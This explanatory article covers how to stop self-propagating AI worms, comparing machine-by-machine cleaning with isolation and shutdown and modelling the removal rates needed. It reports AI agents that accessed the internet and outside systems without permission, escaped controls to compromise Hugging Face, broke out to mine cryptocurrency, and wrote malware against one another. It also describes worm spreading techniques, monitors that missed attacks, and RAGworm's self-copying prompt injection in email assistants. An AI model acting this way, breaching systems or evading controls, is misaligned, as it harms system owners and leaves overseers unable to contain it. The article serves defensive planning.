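# Stopping a self-propagating AI network: cleaning machines one by one or shutting down infrastructure

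## What a self-propagating AI network is, and the ways to stop one

A self-propagating AI network is a set of copies of an AI model that break into computers, run on them, and spread to others without human help. People can try to stop one by cleaning the infected computers one at a time, or by disconnecting or shutting down the networks, servers and services that the copies use, which also deprives everyone else of them. A large outbreak would probably call for some of both, and the hard decisions are how much of each to use, in what order, and on whose authority.

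### Terms

A host is any machine on a network, such as a server, laptop, router or television box. A worm is a program that copies itself from one host to the next without human help. A botnet is a group of infected hosts under a common controller, typically a criminal who sends them commands through a server and uses them to send spam or flood websites with traffic. Criminals can use a worm to build a botnet, but a worm can also run without a controller once someone has released it.

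A model's weights are the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. Some developers publish this file, and anyone with a copy of such an "open-weight" model can run it without asking the developer. Inference is running a trained model to get output, which takes memory and processing power.

An AI worm is a worm that uses a language model to work out how to enter each new host. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, described how such a worm could sustain itself by carrying the model's weights as it spreads, or downloading them again from a public site, and then running the model on the machines it has taken over. A self-propagating AI network is all the hosts on which copies of the worm run, and the links between them. Not every host has to run the model. In the laboratory worm described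 in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the more powerful machines ran it for the weaker ones.

A limited search of the news up to 5 December 2026 found no report of a self-sustaining AI worm outside a laboratory. The articles it found, dated June to October 2026, covered experiments and commentary on them. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns* (Mogensen, 2026) reported that the worm built by Guan and colleagues never left an isolated virtual network. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quoted Zhou and Freeman as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The lack of reports is only moderate evidence that no self-sustaining AI worm is spreading outside laboratories, since a slow infection of household devices could go unnoticed for some time.

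The gap between the laboratory and the outside world may also be closing. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman expected that by the end of the year small models would reach the level at which stronger models could already replicate from start to finish in simplified tests. An expert interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* pointed to another experiment, in which the success rate of Anthropic's leading models at the complete task rose from 6% to 81% within 12 months.

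### Why a patch stops one kind of worm and only slows the other

A classic worm enters hosts by routes its author built in beforehand. WannaCry, which encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017 and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, spread through a known software flaw. Owners could close that route by installing the vendor's patch for the flaw. Some worms have several routes, but the list is finite, and Guan and colleagues observed that patching everything on it has so far been enough to interrupt the spread. This defence failed when owners were slow to install patches. The patch that would have blocked WannaCry had been available for months before the worm struck.

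The model in an AI worm examines a host, proposes an attack, reads the result and revises the plan if the attack fails, rather than working from a fixed list of attacks. If an office has just patched the flaw that let the worm in, a copy on a neighbouring machine may discover that staff reuse an administrator's password, that a shared folder has the wrong permissions, or that a different flaw made public last week is still unpatched. No vendor can issue a patch for the password or the folder, because neither is a fault in the software. David Lie, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told Mogensen that older worms could only follow their designer's instructions, while one that runs on AI can learn as it goes.

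*You can't patch your way out of it* (Page, 2026) gives the popular version of this argument, and also notes that some experts see no reason to panic. The title goes too far, because an AI worm still needs a weakness to exploit, and patches remove weaknesses. Guan and colleagues placed at least one exploitable weakness on every host in their test network, ran no antivirus software or active firewall, and let every machine reach every other. They acknowledge that their results do not show whether the worm could find rare weaknesses in a mostly well-defended network, or survive while defenders were watching for it. The worm was also slower than earlier worms because each target required hundreds of rounds of inference, which leaves defenders days to react.

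The right patch protects a machine from a classic worm for good. An AI worm may get back into a cleaned and patched machine by another route, so the defender can't treat that machine as permanently safe. Cutting connections is less vulnerable to this problem, because a copy that cannot reach a machine cannot attack it, whatever flaws the machine has. This is the main reason an AI worm strengthens the case for isolation and shutdown over cleaning alone, despite their drawbacks.

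The distinction depends on how the worm behaves after release, not on the tools used to write it. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study from the research organisation GovAI, examines the danger that AI could help people write worms like WannaCry. If such a worm relies on a fixed set of flaws, it is a classic worm from the defender's point of view, even if an AI model found all of them.

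### The ladder of measures

Defenders have six broad measures, which run from one machine to the whole internet.

| Measure | Example | Who can take it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean one host | A technician erases an infected laptop, reinstalls it from a trusted copy and changes the stolen password | The owner, or a firm the owner hires |
| Isolate one host | A technician unplugs the network cable of an infected server and leaves the power on | The owner; the internet provider for a home connection; the cloud company for a rented machine |
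| Isolate a segment | A hospital blocks all traffic between its scanners and its other computers | The owner of the network |
| Take down a service | A hosting company removes the site from which the copies download their weights | The company that runs the service, by choice or under a legal order |
| Shut down an organisation's network | A manufacturer disconnects all its factories and offices, healthy machines included | The organisation's management |
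| Filter or shut down the internet | Providers block one type of traffic for all their customers, or cut off a region | Internet providers, by choice or on a government's order |

The first measure, remediation, means removing the infection and closing the way it came in. Rebuilding a machine, which means erasing it and reinstalling its software from a trusted copy, removes the infection thoroughly. But it doesn't close the way in if the trusted copy contains the same weakness.

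An organisation can isolate part of its network only if it has already divided the network so that machines in one part cannot freely reach another. This is called segmentation. Guan and colleagues recommended fine-grained segmentation, along with systems that check every access request afresh, as direct ways to limit the spread of an AI worm. Their test network had no segmentation, which they acknowledged made it the worst case in this respect.

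Broader measures generally require the defender to know less about the infection, but they do more harm to healthy machines. To clean a laptop, the defender has to know that it is infected. To isolate a hospital's scanners, it is enough to know that the infection is somewhere among them. A company can disconnect everything without locating a single copy. This matters a good deal with an AI worm, whose copies might learn to hide. The laboratory worm left plain traces, but Guan and colleagues had deliberately built it without any means of concealment, and they warned that a future attacker could have the model erase logs or imitate normal traffic.

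A takedown, the removal of a server, domain name or account that a malicious network relies on, is an exception to the pattern. It requires precise knowledge of what the network depends on, but with that knowledge it can prevent a great deal of damage with little harm to anyone else. WannaCry's code, for example, contained an accidental kill switch, which halted the attack after seven hours. Halstead and Righetti put the damage from WannaCry at roughly $1 billion, and estimated that worst-case versions of it and of NotPetya, another 2017 worm, could plausibly have caused damage on the order of $100 billion.

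An AI worm that carries its own weights may have no central point for defenders to switch off, because inference is spread across the infected hosts. Zhou and Freeman reached this conclusion, as did Guan and colleagues independently. It applies to a worm that is fully self-contained. If a worm downloaded its weights from a public site, or used stolen accounts with a commercial AI service to get a better model, defenders could remove the weights from the site or close the accounts.

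### Who holds the switches

Owners have the widest powers over their machines and normally the clearest right to use those powers. A company with a security team can decide on its own to clean, isolate or disconnect its machines. A household with an off-brand television box, one of the devices that concerned Zhou and Freeman, has the same right but probably doesn't know that anything is wrong.

An internet provider can disconnect a customer or block a type of traffic, but it usually cannot repair the customer's device. A cloud company, which rents out computers in its data centres, can switch off the rented machines and close the customer's account. Both can act only within their own networks, and both have contracts with the customers they would be cutting off. A court can order a reluctant company to act, or order the transfer of a domain name that criminals are using. But its orders bind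 only those within its jurisdiction, and a worm can spread to other countries faster than a legal request can reach them.

An AI developer has strong control over copies of a model that run on its own servers, but almost none over copies that run elsewhere. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked each of the malicious activities it identified on its platform and had shared information with government authorities and industry partners. OpenAI has gone further towards an emergency brake, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Its monitoring system alerts staff when an agent, an AI model that carries out tasks by itself, appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. These measures don't work on an open-weight model running on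 a stolen machine. Guan and colleagues called developers' controls "structurally irrelevant" to halting a worm that uses such a model. Even perfect controls would not stop it, because the worm never sends the developer a request to refuse.

Governments can give orders to all of these parties. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes a 2026 order from the US Commerce Department that required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most recent frontier models. The department cited national security and was not responding to a worm, but the order shows that a government can restrict a commercial AI service. A more ambitious 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, would give governments some control over the hardware. Axios described the proposal, which calls for AI chips that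 run only with valid authorisation. Countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate to build the mechanism into all of them. Even then, it would not stop copies running on the ordinary processors of household devices.

### Three starting points

Which of these switches matters most depends on how the outbreak began.

The most familiar case is malware that somebody releases on purpose. Halstead and Righetti found that individual hackers regularly launched worms between 1998 and 2005, infecting thousands to tens of millions of systems, while states have carried out the recent major attacks. Better security had made such attacks too difficult for individuals, but AI might make them feasible again. Attackers already use AI for other purposes. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers cases of abuse from December 2025 through August 2026. When a release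 is deliberate, defenders face a person who can repair the worm and launch it again after a successful clean-up, but the police can also look for that person.

In the second case, an AI escapes its developer's control with no criminal behind it. Smaller incidents of this general type have happened. Pixel Envy's *Fuck Everything, Says Anthropic, We Have Three Models Hacking Infrastructure* quotes Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have obtained internet access. The team found three incidents in which a model got onto the internet and then entered an outside organisation's live systems without permission. OpenAI agents escaped their intended controls and worked together to compromise Hugging Face's systems, which host a platform for sharing AI models. According to Live Science, scientists linked with the Chinese company Alibaba described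 an experimental agent that broke out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency.

To form a self-propagating network, an AI model would have to gain unauthorised access to other machines, copy its weights to them and run there. Until it does all three, the developer can end the incident by switching off its own servers, however many outside systems the model has reached. After that, switching off those servers would do little. Defenders would face the same task as with a criminal's worm, except that there would be no culprit whose arrest might help.

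In the third case, agents run out of control but stay inside the developer's own data centre. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has concluded that models could already start small "rogue deployments" of this kind inside AI companies, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. Agents can cause this sort of trouble without a grand aim. In a test described in ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other*, several agents that did not know about one another worked on one virtual machine, each instructed to convert the same system into a different programming language. When they detected the conflicting activity, they wrote self-replicating malware to attack one another within four hours.

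Here a single owner controls every host and can, in principle, cut the power to all of them. It is harder to notice the problem in time and to be willing to interrupt a service that many customers rely on. Anthropic tested its own monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. Axios reports that the system missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight of the 40 every time. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

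## Finding out what the network needs to run and spread

Defenders must first work out what the copies need, because a measure that doesn't deprive them of any of it will not stop them. An AI worm needs a way into the next machine, computing power to run its model, and the model's weights. Its copies may also need contact with one another to share computing power and stolen passwords. Defenders can cut off contact more reliably than any of the other needs. They can often cut off computing power too, as long as the worm needs expensive chips that only a few machines have. They can close some of the ways in but can never be certain of closing them all, and they can withhold the weights only from a worm that downloads them.

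The evidence comes from laboratory experiments. In each one, the researchers supplied something that a real worm would have to find for itself, so the success rates mean little unless the reader knows what that was.

### Ways in

Guan and colleagues released their worm 15 times into a virtual company network of 33 machines, letting it run for seven days each time without human help. On average, it took administrator control of 23.1 machines, or 70% of the network, and started a working copy of itself on 20.4. The paper gives the first figure as 73.8% of the network, but that is a share of only the 31.3 machines whose flaw the worm had correctly identified. The copies infected more machines, for about five generations in an average run and seven at most.

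Single attacks failed more often than they worked. The worm identified the right weakness in 82% of its attempts but gained administrator control in only 44%. Once it had control, it installed a working copy 88% of the time. In two thirds of the failed break-ins, the model had chosen a suitable attack but made a mistake in the code, such as a mismatched quotation mark. Repeated attempts made up for these failures, because when one copy gave up on a machine, another tried later with a different line of reasoning. If the attempts were independent, a machine would have less than one chance in five of surviving three of them. In practice, some machines were much harder to break into than others, and about ten of the 33 held out for the whole week. Still, a machine that has repelled one attack is not safe while other copies can reach it, so reducing the number that can reach it helps even if nobody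 can find its flaw.

Quick patching helps less than it used to. Guan and colleagues added three machines with flaws made public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended, and gave the worm access to the published advisories. The worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. An organisation that takes a month to install a patch would give such a worm several weeks to exploit the flaw.

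All these figures come from an undefended network where every machine had a weakness and there were no barriers between machines, so they are a poor guide to how far the worm would spread in a well-run company.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, published a comparable test in May 2026. Each model had to break into a remote computer, install the necessary software, copy model weights across and start a working replica, which then attacked a new target. Here too, the model had a known type of flaw to find. The researchers used four, including faulty access controls and badly filtered database queries. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the 81% success rate mentioned earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.6-27B, a much smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba, each succeeded 33% of the time, while the older and larger Qwen 3.5-122B succeeded between 6% and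 19% of the time.

Anthropic and OpenAI control access to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so either company could cut off a worm that relied on its model. A worm that runs on stolen hardware has to use a model whose weights it can obtain and that the hardware can run, which is why computing power matters so much to the defender.

### Computing power

The worm built by Guan and colleagues uses a model that needs a graphics processor with about 80 gigabytes of memory, a type of chip that companies buy mainly for AI work. Only five of the 33 machines in the test network counted as having one. A copy of the worm on any of the other 28 could run commands but not the model, so it sent its observations to a machine with a graphics processor, where the model worked out the next step and sent back instructions. If that machine was overloaded or disappeared, the copy switched to another.

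This arrangement gives defenders an opportunity early in an intrusion. Until the worm captures a graphics processor inside the company, its copies there depend on machines it infected earlier outside the company. If the company cut its internet connection during this period, the copies would remain but would have no model to direct them. Once the worm holds a suitable machine inside, the company also has to isolate its own graphics-processor machines. Guan and colleagues did not test either step, but both follow from the worm's design.

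The main experiment could not measure how much a shortage of computing power would slow the worm. To run several copies of the test network at once, Guan and colleagues served all inference from a shared pool of their own processors. The worm therefore had computing power before it captured any machine, and they acknowledge that their propagation times may be too short as a result. In a separate test, the worm managed to set up the model on a captured machine that had a graphics processor in 22 of 32 attempts.

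A list of the machines with large graphics processors is therefore among the most useful documents an ordinary company can have ready, and it will usually be short. A cloud company or a university with a research cluster has a harder task, because it may own thousands of such machines and rent them to customers who would notice an outage at once. Guan and colleagues say that the classes of processor they used have shipped in the millions over the past four years.

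The list would be useless against a worm that could run on almost anything. Zhou and Freeman tested whether that is possible with 15 off-brand Android television boxes, which cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory each. They used a version of Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, with 26 billion adjustable numbers, called parameters. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, a model of that size fills about 13 gigabytes, so no single box could hold it. 量子位, a Chinese technology outlet, reports in *Claude团队又搞事* that each box held two of the layers the model uses to process text in sequence, and passed its result to the next box. The researchers split the model and installed it themselves.

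It worked, at 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word, so the 15 boxes together produced roughly a thousand words an hour. Guan and colleagues' worm made hundreds of requests to its model for every machine it attacked. If an attack took 300 requests with 500-token answers (illustrative round numbers), one group of boxes would need more than four days for each target. That fits Zhou and Freeman's expectation that such a worm would take days to double in size.

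A large number of devices could make up for some of the slowness. At its peak the Kimwolf botnet had infected more than two million devices, most of them cheap television boxes and routers. According to an article by 量子位, that many devices, in groups of 15, could run about 133,000 copies of the model at once and produce a total of 80,000 tokens a second, about as much as 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. At the speed measured in the experiment, the total would be nearer 52,000. Either way, one of the largest botnets ever found would give an AI worm about as much computing power as a handful of ordinary AI servers. If computing power is the main concern, a defender who has to choose between protecting a small data centre and cleaning a million television boxes should usually start with the data centre.

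量子位 also claims that unplugging any one box would make no difference to such a network. This is true of the network as a whole but not of the group that the box belongs to. Every token has to pass through every layer, so the other 14 boxes can produce nothing until another device takes over the missing two layers. A worm could keep spare copies of each layer, but each model would then need more devices, so fewer models could run. Household devices also drop off the internet all the time on their own.

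A model small enough for one cheap device avoids this problem but isn't yet useful for much. Saxton put a one-billion-parameter model (a 768-megabyte file) on the small computer that controls the lights at home, and gave the model three rules and a list of three devices. It followed the rules, but then reported switching on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. This was one person's trial on one evening, but a worm would need a much more reliable model.

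### The weights, and getting them to run

Defenders can stop a worm from downloading its weights, but a worm that carries them has to copy large files to each new device. At four bits per parameter, a model with eight billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes. Television boxes download that much when somebody watches a film, but they rarely upload that much to a stranger's device, so an internet provider might find some infected homes by looking for such uploads.

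Once a worm has the model file, it still has to get the model running, which may be the hardest step for a worm that has to cope with many kinds of device. On an unfamiliar computer, drivers can clash, software versions may not match and memory can run out. Zhou and Freeman asked a model with nine billion parameters to get another model running on nine types of hardware, from hobbyist boards to a powerful gaming card, and it succeeded on eight. When models left notes for later copies about what had gone wrong, success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (2026). Those notes have to be stored or sent somewhere, so a defender who erases them or blocks their transfer makes each new copy start from scratch.

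Zhou and Freeman tested the whole sequence by building a closed network of eight cloud computers that behaved like Android devices and planting a worm on one of them. The worm had to find the other machines, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. No other open-weight model in the test completed every step. Smaller models could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence.

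量子位 reports that GLM-5.2 installed a different model on these machines, one with eight billion parameters, rather than itself. The smaller models' failures suggest that an eight-billion-parameter model could not have continued the spread alone. For defenders, this is the main gap between the experiment and a self-sustaining network. If a large model has to direct the spread, defenders can look for where it runs.

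Other simplifications made the task easier. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) noted that Anthropic had removed some security steps. The most important was a login. The researchers left open a port that developers use to test Android devices, with no password, so they describe the results as an upper bound.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, thought this undermined the whole exercise. According to Nolan, Kurtzer objected that the researchers had used their test software to start the models, had instructed them to spread, and had purposely left the target machines without a login. Kurtzer wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and even so "failed to demonstrate the headline."

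The objection about open access is right about the eight-machine test, which provides almost no evidence about whether a small model can break into a protected device. But both Guan and colleagues' worm and Palisade's models had to break into each machine, so not every AI worm depends on open access. The instruction to spread would be a serious objection to a claim that AI models want to replicate, but it matters less to someone responding to an outbreak, because a criminal who releases a worm will tell it to spread. Kurtzer's broader point holds, because no single experiment has yet shown a small model that breaks in, carries its own weights and runs only on cheap devices it has captured.

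Zhou and Freeman forecast that models with up to 30 billion parameters would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. As of 5 December 2026, it is unclear whether any model of that size has done so. In May, Qwen 3.6-27B, which is within the size limit, completed a third of its attempts at Palisade's tasks. This suggests that the forecast is plausible but doesn't confirm it, because the two teams set different tasks.

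In an earlier study, from 2025, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai asked 32 AI systems to start a separate working copy of themselves. Eleven succeeded, including one built on a model with only 14 billion parameters. Guan and colleagues count this among the studies that show replication is an emerging ability but do not test whether a model can spread by breaking into a varied set of machines. For defenders, Pan's results show that copying the weights and starting them up is no longer much of an obstacle on a computer where the model already has permission to do so.

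### Contact between copies

The copies of Guan and colleagues' worm cooperated closely. Before attacking a machine, a copy reserved it through a shared coordination service so that no other copy would attack it too. When a copy found a password, it posted it to a common store, and another copy could use it moments later on a different machine. New copies received a list of the remaining targets. Copies without graphics processors had to contact another machine for every decision.

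Cutting this contact therefore leaves the weaker machines without a model, stops stolen passwords from circulating, and makes the remaining copies duplicate one another's work. But it doesn't remove the infection. A copy on an isolated machine may resume as soon as somebody reconnects the machine, and a copy on a machine with its own graphics processor can keep attacking whatever it can still reach.

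To cut contact, defenders need to know which machines are communicating with each other. This was easy to see with the laboratory worm because its copies called back regularly on unusual network ports, added their own access keys to machines they had entered, and tried the same passwords on one host after another. A better-disguised worm would still have trouble hiding its requests to a model on another machine, since they have to cross the network even if the copies encrypt them or mix them with ordinary traffic.

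Defenders should look for these signs from outside the infected machines. The worm sometimes rewrote its own code when an attack or a copy failed, and Guan and colleagues concluded that they couldn't trust the logs it produced. They checked each machine with separate probes instead, and enforced the limits on network traffic from the underlying host system, which the worm couldn't access. A company isolating a server should likewise block it at the network switch or unplug the network cable, because a worm with administrator control can undo a firewall setting on the server itself.

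### Worms that spread as text

Some AI worms don't break into machines. RAGworm, which Stav Cohen and colleagues demonstrated in 2025, was a piece of text in an email. When an AI email assistant retrieved the message while preparing a reply, the text caused the assistant to include a copy in what it sent, and the next person's assistant could then pick it up. Guan and colleagues distinguish this from their own worm because here the language model is attacked and transmits the text, but doesn't plan attacks on other computers. The text needs no stolen processor or model weights because it uses assistants that people already run. It does need somewhere to stay between uses, such as a mailbox, the assistant's saved memory or a configuration file that the assistant reads when it starts. Cleaning therefore means clearing the memory and configuration files and deleting the messages that carry the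 text. Reinstalling the operating system won't help if the owner then restores the same memory from a backup. To stop the spread during cleaning, the company that runs the assistant can prevent it from sending messages without a person's approval.

### What defenders can cut

| What the copies need | Measure that cuts it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A way into the next machine | Patches and new passwords reduce the number of ways in; isolation and segmentation block the path to the machine | The worm of Guan and colleagues took control of 70% of a network with a flaw on every machine |
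| Large graphics processors | Isolate or switch off the few machines that have them, and cut the link to infected machines outside | Five of 33 machines could serve the rest in the design of Guan and colleagues; nobody has tested the cut |
| Many small devices working together | Internet providers disconnect the devices or block traffic between them | Zhou and Freeman ran one model across 15 television boxes, very slowly and after installing it by hand |
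| Weights from a public site | The site removes the file, or network owners block access to it | Zhou and Freeman describe this as one way for a worm to get its weights |
| Weights that the worm carries | No central measure; isolate infected machines and look for large uploads | GLM-5.2 set up a smaller model on all eight machines in four of five trials, with access left open |
| A model on a developer's servers | The developer closes the account or stops the model | Anthropic controls access to Claude Opus 4.6, the most successful model in Palisade's test |
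| Contact with other copies | Segmentation, isolation, or blocking the traffic between copies | Copies in the test by Guan and colleagues shared passwords, targets and computing power |
| For a text worm, an assistant that stores and forwards the text | Clear memory, configuration files and messages; require approval before the assistant sends anything | RAGworm spread between email assistants in a laboratory demonstration |

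## Working out how fast infected machines must be removed

Cleaning shrinks an outbreak only if defenders remove infected machines faster than new ones become infected. If the number of infected machines doubles every three days, the average machine can stay infected for no more than about 4.3 days. Defenders who can't work that fast also have to slow the spread by cutting connections.

### The basic model

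Let i be the share of vulnerable machines that are infected at a given moment. Let b, the spread rate, be the number of machines that one infected machine would infect per day if all the others were still clean. As the infection grows, a share i of the worm's targets already have it, so only the remaining 1 − i can produce new infections. Meanwhile, defenders remove a share g of the infected machines per day. The infected share therefore changes at the rate

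di/dt = b·i·(1 − i) − g·i

*How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) derives this equation, without the last term, for Code Red, a 2001 worm that attacked Microsoft web servers.

At the start i is close to zero, so the right-hand side is roughly (b − g)·i. The outbreak shrinks from the start only if g is greater than b. If g is smaller, the number of infected machines grows exponentially, doubling about every 0.693/(b − g) days. Counting victims gives the same threshold. An infected machine infects b others a day and stays infected for 1/g days on average, so it infects an average of b/g others before defenders remove it. The outbreak grows if b/g is above one.

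Zhou and Freeman expect an AI worm on household devices to have a doubling time of days, and Nolan gives the doubling time as a few days. Nobody has measured it in a real outbreak, so three days is an assumption. If no machines are cleaned, doubling every three days implies an infection rate b of 0.693/3, or 0.231 a day. For the outbreak to shrink, infected machines must therefore be removed within an average of 1/0.231 days, or 4.3 days.

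That time starts when the machine becomes infected. If a company takes two days to notice an infection, it has 2.3 days left to find a technician and clean the machine. Defenders who estimate b from the growth they observe must add the rate at which they are already cleaning machines. If the number of infected machines doubles every three days while defenders clean 10% of them a day, b is 0.331 and the deadline is three days.

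The removal rate is a share of the infected machines, but a repair crew can usually clean only a fixed number a day. A crew that can clean 100 a day can hold back this worm while fewer than about 430 machines are infected. With 1,000 infected, it would have to clean 231 a day. If the worm then spread unchecked among a large enough population, the crew needed would double in size every three days. After three weeks, 128,000 machines would be infected and the defenders would have to clean almost 30,000 a day.

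Machines that nobody finds are a worse problem. Suppose defenders remove four in five infected machines the moment they are infected, but never find the fifth. The hidden machines keep infecting others, and one in five of those also stays hidden, so the network still doubles every 15 days. Faster removal alone could not stop this growth. This is a serious weakness of cleaning television boxes and routers, because their owners rarely check them.

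### Deadlines for Code Red and Slammer

Code Red infected more than 359,000 machines on 19 July 2001. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines running Microsoft database software in January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives doubling times of about 37 minutes for Code Red and 8.5 seconds (±1 second) for Slammer.

Both worms picked internet addresses at random, so researchers could measure their spread from a distance. Any block of addresses receives a fixed fraction of all the attacks, so the number arriving there rises in proportion to the number of infected machines. For Code Red, Staniford and colleagues found that a spread rate of 1.8 an hour was a good fit for hourly counts of attempted connections at the Chemical Abstracts Service. They counted attempts rather than distinct attacking addresses because a newly infected machine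 may take a while to reach any particular site, so the count of addresses lags behind the infection.

For Slammer, the best early data came from an otherwise unused network at the University of Wisconsin that logged every packet sent to it. Moore and colleagues knew how many addresses the network covered, so they could scale its packet count up to the whole internet. The recording stopped after about 2 minutes and 40 seconds, but by then the worm had almost reached its maximum rate of attack. From several datasets, they estimated that each infected machine initially infected about seven others a minute. Their journal article, *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003), reports a fitted rate of 6.7 a minute for one of those datasets.

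These spread rates do not match the published doubling times. By the formula above, Code Red's rate of 1.8 an hour gives a doubling time of 23 minutes, and Slammer's rate of 7 a minute gives 5.9 seconds. The published 8.5 seconds for Slammer looks like 60 seconds divided by seven, which is the average time an infected machine takes to infect one other. The total more than doubles in that time because new victims also start attacking. The Code Red figure may have been calculated in a similar way. Staniford (2001), in a message to a security mailing list, put the July rate at 1.6 to 1.8 an hour, and 60 minutes divided by 1.6 is 37.5 minutes.

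| Worm | Published or assumed doubling time | Removal deadline it implies | Fitted spread rate | Removal deadline it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI worm on household devices | 3 days (assumed) | 4.3 days | None available | None available |
| Code Red, July 2001 | 37 minutes | 53 minutes | 1.8 an hour | 33 minutes |
| Slammer, January 2003 | 8.5 seconds | 12 seconds | 7 a minute | 9 seconds |

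The discrepancy makes no practical difference to a defender, because nobody can find and clean a database server in 9 seconds or in 12. Many sites blocked Slammer's traffic within an hour, but by then the worm had infected almost every vulnerable machine, so the filters relieved congested networks without limiting the spread. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms had to be automatic. *Internet Quarantine*, by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, examines what containment would require.

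A four-day deadline gives people time to meet, decide and act, but Guan and colleagues expect it to shorten as inference becomes faster. If an AI worm spread ten times faster than assumed here, the deadline would fall from 4.3 days to about ten hours.

Defenders can also lower b by reducing the number of vulnerable machines the worm can reach. When Code Red became active again on 1 August 2001 with the same code, Staniford and colleagues measured a rate of only about 0.7 an hour. They inferred that owners had fixed slightly more than half the vulnerable machines in the intervening 11 days. By the formula, the lower rate lengthened the doubling time from 23 minutes to about an hour. A second outbreak still occurred, because 0.7 an hour was far faster than anybody was removing infected machines.

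### Cleaned machines that become infected again

The equation above assumes that a cleaned machine is immediately vulnerable again, so defenders who work too slowly will never finish. The infection grows until new infections balance removals. This happens when b·(1 − i) equals g, which puts the infected share at 1 − g/b. Suppose defenders remove 10% of infected machines a day, so that the average machine stays infected for ten days. With b at 0.231, the infected share settles at 57%. If there were 100,000 vulnerable machines, defenders would clean about 5,700 a day, and the worm would infect the same number.

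If cleaning instead made a machine permanently immune, the infected share at the same b and g would peak at about 20% and then fall to zero as the worm ran short of targets. But the threshold at the start would be the same, and about 86% of machines would still be infected at some point. To protect more of them, defenders would have to clean faster, cut connections, or patch machines before the worm reached them.

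Restarting a server infected with Code Red removed the worm but left the flaw open, so the server could catch it again, while installing the patch made the server immune. In *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002) rejected the model with reinfection for outbreaks of a single worm because a patched or cleaned computer is likely to be immune to that worm. This reasoning is weaker for an AI worm, which may find another way in. Guan and colleagues note that surviving copies of their worm could reinfect cleaned machines. A real outbreak would probably fall between the models with and without reinfection, and defenders could tell which was closer by counting how many cleaned machines are infected again.

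The 57% may be too low for a worm like the one in the experiment. In the equation, the worm in effect picks addresses at random, so at the balance point 57% of its attacks hit machines it has already infected. The copies in the experiment could recognise and skip machines that other copies had taken. A worm that wasted no attacks would keep growing as long as b exceeded g, until it held nearly every vulnerable machine. The removal rate needed to shrink the outbreak would stay the same, but there would be more reason to exceed it.

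### Combining cleaning with cutting connections

If defenders cut the spread between machines by a share c, the spread rate falls to b·(1 − c). The number of infected machines then starts to fall when the removal rate g exceeds b·(1 − c), or equivalently when c exceeds 1 − g/b. At a removal rate of 10% a day, defenders have to cut the spread by 57%.

This is the same 57% as before because the outbreak stops growing once that share of the worm's attacks infects no new machines. In the earlier case, those attacks landed on machines that were already infected. Blocking connections can stop the same share of attacks before more than half the machines are infected.

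| Average time a machine stays infected | Removal rate per day | Doubling time if nobody cuts connections | Share of the spread to cut before cleaning wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 25% | The outbreak shrinks | None |
| 5 days | 20% | 22 days | 13% |
| 10 days | 10% | 5.3 days | 57% |
| 20 days | 5% | 3.8 days | 78% |
| 30 days | 3.3% | 3.5 days | 86% |

The table assumes that b is 0.231 and that cleaned machines can be reinfected. A defender who needs five days per machine is close to stopping the network and might succeed by also blocking a few connections. One who needs a month has to block almost all the spread, so blocking contributes more than cleaning.

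Once removal passes the threshold, the number of infected machines starts to fall, but it can fall slowly. If defenders cut 80% of the spread and remove 10% of infected machines a day, the number halves every 13 days. Getting from 50,000 infected machines to 100 would take nearly four months. Even if defenders cut all the spread, it would take two months. An organisation that disconnects its networks to give its technicians time should check how long they will need, because it may not be able to stay disconnected that long.

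Cutting the spread by 57% can also require blocking more than 57% of connections. A worm that attacks addresses at random wastes every attack that a barrier stops, but an AI worm whose speed depends on inference could use that computing power to attack a machine it can still reach. Defenders should therefore judge a barrier by whether new infections per day fall.

### When 15 machines share one model

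A worm that splits its model across several devices could be much more fragile. Suppose a worm used the 15-device arrangement from Zhou and Freeman's television-box experiment, without spares, and defenders removed a random 10% of the devices. Each group would keep working only if all 15 of its devices survived, so only about 21% of the groups (0.9^15) would still work. Removing 20% of the devices would leave fewer than 4% of the groups working.

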